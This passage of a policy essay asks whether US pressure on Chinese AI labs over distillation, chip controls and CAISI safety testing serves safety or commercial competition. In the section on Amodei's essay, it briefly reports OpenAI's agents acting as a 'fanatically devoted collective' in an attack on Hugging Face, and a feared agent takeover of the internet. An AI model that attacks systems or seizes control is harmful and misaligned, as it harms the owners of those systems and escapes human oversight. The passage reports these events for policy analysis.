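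Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Four of the 12 (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out between July and September 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind and given the wrong period. That wouldn't make the accusation false, but it is a careless mistake in a document that accuses named companies of malicious conduct, and it gives Chinese officials an easy reply.

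American companies also distil each other's models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The American answer is that the Chinese campaigns involved fraud and evasion on a much larger scale. That distinction is fair, but it concerns contracts and access rather than safety.

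Distillation would be a safety problem if copied models lost their safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this argument in a memo published in April. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

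A model trained on another model's answers learns what those answers contain. If a company trains its model on millions of answers to programming questions, the model gets better at programming, but few of those answers are refusals, so it learns little about when to refuse. The filters and account checks around Claude or GPT are separate programs and don't carry over.

"Strip" is the wrong word, though, because the new model never had those protections. Developers can add their own refusal training, and some do. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious requests, even though the agencies list its developer, Z.ai, among the distillers. Some models from Mistral and Google refused very few of the dangerous biology questions in the BioTIER study, and nobody blames distillation for that. Weak guardrails are mostly a choice the developer makes afterwards, so a Chinese company could stop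 distilling and still publish an unsafe model, or keep distilling and publish a fairly safe one.

Distillation does pose a different safety risk, which American officials mention less. It shortens the time between an American model's release and the release of a downloadable equivalent. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, estimated that computing power alone would give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. If that is roughly right, defenders would have about twice as long to repair their systems without distillation. People who use the estimate admit that the evidence for it is thin. It also covers general ability rather than hacking specifically, so the effect on hacking could be larger or smaller.

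The agencies led with competition rather than safety. Their summary describes a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). One of the agencies' remedies also works against making Chinese models safer. They advise American companies to secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and those answers could become training data for models that banks and hospitals around the world download.

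The advisory seems to be mainly a complaint about intellectual property and the American lead, though it would have a real but secondary safety benefit if it worked. ASIS International quotes an analyst, Qian, who says that beliefs about distillation, "whether fully substantiated or not", lead Americans to see competition with China as a matter of national security. This is probably how safety and competition came to be mixed up.

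### Amodei's essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, combines a safety argument with a call for restricting China. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and because OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" when they attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

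His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wants any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the United States to protect that lead by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment and cracking down on unauthorised distillation. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic's reasoning is that if AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept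 one only if China slows down as well.

If American labs had a seven-month lead and slowed to half their normal speed while Chinese labs carried on as before, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after 14 months. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, so on Amodei's assumptions chip controls give American labs more time for safety work.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of this argument. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI, and that he credits American companies with "carefully preventing" failures that keep happening to them. DeepSeek's release policy and the *Qiushi* essay have since strengthened the first objection. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country could have the best model while the other has more factories and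 robots using AI. He also warns that a very large American lead could tempt Chinese leaders to act before it became permanent.

The commercial objection to pacing is that it would preserve the current ranking of AI developers while Anthropic is in the lead. Amodei does write that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic also wanted the same restrictions before the summer's incidents. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic urges policymakers to tighten chip controls, disrupt distillation and help democracies adopt AI faster. Faster adoption would presumably bring Anthropic more customers.

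Given that history, the safety scare didn't produce Anthropic's position on China, and Amodei didn't invent it to win a quarrel over Kimi K3. Anthropic also gave up some revenue for that position in September 2025, when it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Amodei seems to believe what he writes, but his company also stands to gain if people act on it. Readers can check his argument without deciding which matters more to him.

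The argument's weak point is its assumption that Chinese labs would keep progressing at the same pace. ChinaTalk's article estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American labs release fewer new models, Chinese labs have less to learn from. If an American slowdown to half speed also cut Chinese progress by a quarter, the seven-month lead would last 28 months instead of 14. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own labs without first reaching an agreement with China.

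Chip controls still matter, because the estimate depends on American labs having about 16 times as much computing power. But it removes much of the urgency from the claim that safety at home has to wait for action against China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation with speed limits, welcomed the incident channel and still wanted to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Global Times had called the first essay a plan to contain China, and its Chinese readers would find nothing in the second to change their minds.

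### CAISI's reports

The third dispute is about how to measure safety. In August, a blog linked to the state broadcaster CCTV called for a "scientific definition" of model safety rather than one "unilaterally imposed by a ...", according to TNW. The blog was criticizing Anthropic, but the same complaint applies to CAISI.

It is easy to make a case that the demands serve competition. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls. When the department created CAISI from the former US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it gave the centre two tasks: testing AI and representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. After CAISI published its first comparison of American models with DeepSeek's that September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An agency that also promotes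 its own country's industry is likely to have trouble persuading Chinese developers that its tests are fair.

CAISI's results can't be used to tell whether it is biased, because almost any result would suit the administration. Officials can call American models superior when a Chinese model does badly, or call the Chinese model a threat when it does well. Lutnick cited the wide gap CAISI found as a sign of American superiority, and only a year later the House committees cited the narrowing gap as a sign of a Chinese threat.

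CAISI's methods are more informative, and they are mostly sound. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 did well against known hijacking attacks and malicious requests, which a publicity office would not emphasise. It assessed Kimi K3 with a British agency that has no stake in selling American models. It also explains most of its important choices, so outsiders can see where a comparison is uneven.

The testing is most uneven in the refusal tests, where only the American models had outer filters. In a headline, the result sounds like a comparison of the two countries' engineering. The estimated lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro also depends heavily on whether CAISI or DeepSeek chose the tests, and neither choice is neutral.

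CAISI also seems to publish much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, which it tests under agreements with the companies. Some secrecy is reasonable before a release, but the public ends up learning about the faults of Chinese models from the government and those of American models mainly from their developers.

The way politicians have presented the reports is strong evidence that they serve to promote American AI, but the measurements offer little evidence of this. CAISI could answer most of the charge with little extra work by running American open-weight models through every test it gives Chinese ones, on its own servers and with the same settings, and publishing both sets of results. It already included OpenAI's gpt-oss in its 2025 comparison.

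### Do American open-weight models face the same standard?

Three tests could help separate safety motives from competitive ones. The first is whether the United States holds American open-weight models to the same standard it wants for Chinese ones. If the fear is that anyone can download a capable model, the country of origin shouldn't matter much.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra refused no more of the dangerous biology questions than the Chinese models did, but no American official appears to have publicly asked Nvidia to fix this. The House committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and the headings of their recommendations include no safety condition for it. Reflection AI, which released Beam in November, is not one of the Accord's six signatories, but it voluntarily tested Beam for biological risks.

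Congress has found it politically difficult to do better. Supporters of open models attacked the FRONTIER Act in July, though others replied that it would not restrict open models in practice. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argued that no bill can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. The same conflict applies to demands on China, because American officials can't easily ask DeepSeek to withhold weights while telling American companies that they may publish theirs.

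The administration has a partial defence. No American open-weight model seems to match GLM-5.3 at hacking, so the most urgent case happens to be Chinese. The restriction on Fable 5 also suggests that officials will act against an American model that alarms them. But on the record so far, the administration does poorly on this test. It would do well if officials asked Nvidia, Meta and Reflection AI for the same things they want from Z.ai, such as removing dangerous abilities and giving defenders a head start, before any of those American companies publishes a model as strong as GLM-5.3.

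### Would compliance lift any restriction?

If safety were the main aim of the restrictions, a Chinese company that became safer should be able to get some of them removed. As far as anyone outside the government knows, none can. The order against DeepSeek's products doesn't list faults the company could fix. The chip rule has no licence for companies that publish good safety tests. Bessent's sanctions threat concerns distillation, so better guardrails wouldn't address it.

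Events in the autumn came close to testing whether the demands serve safety or competition. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all announced cuts to their models' hacking ability, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls on the day of Alibaba's release. American officials could not have reacted to Alibaba within hours, but none seems to have publicly welcomed any of the cuts since then.

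Defenders of the controls would say this test is unfair, because the controls exist to limit China's military and economic power, and a model that refuses to help criminals doesn't change that. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear programmes while they negotiated. This defence is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. But if it is right, the controls aren't a response to missing safeguards, and officials shouldn't present them as one.

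The controls don't look like pure containment either. Lawder reports that in May the administration cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, and in November Trump suggested selling China the Blackwell chips in two or three years. It isn't obvious why a government would do this if it cared most about safety or was determined to hold China back. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a long-running American dispute between people who want to keep technology at home and people who want to sell it everywhere to make it the world's standard. Chinese companies are dealing with both camps and with a president who moves between them.

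### Would the request survive a Chinese lead?

The third test is to consider what the US would want if Chinese models were the best in the world. Nobody can run this test, but it bears most directly on motive. A government worried about misuse would want safeguards on those models even more, while one worried about competition would focus on catching up and would probably resist any limit on its own labs.

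Bessent's remark in May, the usual evidence of a competitive aim, more likely meant that China wouldn't talk if the United States were behind. He had just said that the American lead was what made Beijing interested. People often take the remark to mean that the United States wouldn't talk. If he meant China, the remark shows how he sees his bargaining power but very little about what he would want from the weaker position. His plan to spread "U.S. values" is better evidence of a competitive aim.

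US officials responded to a commercially competitive Chinese model with a threat of sanctions, and to one that posed a greater security risk with talks. Bessent made the threat on 22 July, within weeks of the release of Kimi K3, which had outranked most American models in popular comparisons but couldn't fully exploit any of the 41 flaws CAISI gave it. GLM-5.3 was far more dangerous at hacking. It led to an urgent assessment, and the negotiators in New York probably had it in mind, but it doesn't seem to have brought a comparable threat. Two cases are weak evidence, and the dispute over distilling Fable complicates the first. Still, the pattern fits the idea that different officials, or the same officials on different days, are pursuing different aims.

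Trump has been the most direct about competition. On 14 September he rejected calls to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. He would be unlikely to accept a Chinese request for guardrails on American models if China were winning.

### What people propose to do about it

McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants to deliberately combine safety and competition. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, he argues that Chinese officials see safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology, and that they will refuse or break any real limit as long as they think they can catch up. He would therefore hold a dialogue on safety alone, keep export controls off its agenda, and tighten those controls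 until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then have a reason to want limits on American AI and would be afraid to cheat.

The first half of this has worked better than critics might have expected. China accepted a dialogue that left out chips, and Xi met Trump days after the November rule. But Chinese officials have agreed to very little in the talks, and the economist Guo Shan told CNA that further safety talks have probably become less likely since the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips.

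The second half is more doubtful. McGuire concedes that nobody could verify an agreement today, and he relies on superior American AI to detect cheating later. His main precedent is the burst of US-Soviet agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the first treaties limiting the two countries' nuclear missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The American lead also might not last. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would give the US 12 times China's computing power in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the US could have anywhere from 5 to 17 times as much, depending on how well China learns to make its own chips.

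Chan would start from the shared risks and leave the rivalry alone. In his interview with his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass, he proposes three measures:

- nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, with common guardrails on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons;
- limited exchanges of information on attempted misuse, such as the prompts and tactics attackers use;
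- an emergency hotline.

The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals pick whichever country's model refuses least. This matters because an attacker can use Chinese and American models together, as the South Korean attacker did. The two governments have since agreed to a version of the third measure. The Institute for Progress has recommended using the dialogue to develop similar guidelines on AI that speeds up AI research, and to prepare ways to verify them.

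Chan's approach requires less of both sides, so it is more likely to produce a result within a year, but nonbinding guidelines won't restrain a company with a strong commercial reason to publish. The approach is also partly competitive, because Chan wants the United States to shape the rules so that China doesn't set them alone. He told reporters before the September talks that he expected no major agreement.

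Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation on safety would consist of while the United States restricts China's computing power, and her question applies to both approaches. Lee told NPR that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a chokehold over its technology.

Warning each other about incidents, comparing test methods and sharing attackers' tactics clearly serve safety, and they need hardly any chips. The governments have also come closest to agreeing on these measures.

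The most effective safeguard against the risks of open-weight models is for a company to keep its strongest model on its own servers. The company must then supply the computing power for every user, whereas one that publishes the weights can leave much of that cost to others. Chip controls therefore make the safer kind of release more expensive for Chinese developers and may push some of them towards publishing weights, as American officials fear. Neither McGuire nor Chan addresses this problem. One possible way around it is for Chinese companies to rent American chips remotely through large American cloud providers, a scenario that Rhodium Group examined for other reasons. Those providers could monitor for misuse, but under this scenario the American advantage in computing power would fall from a peak of 7 times China's in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.
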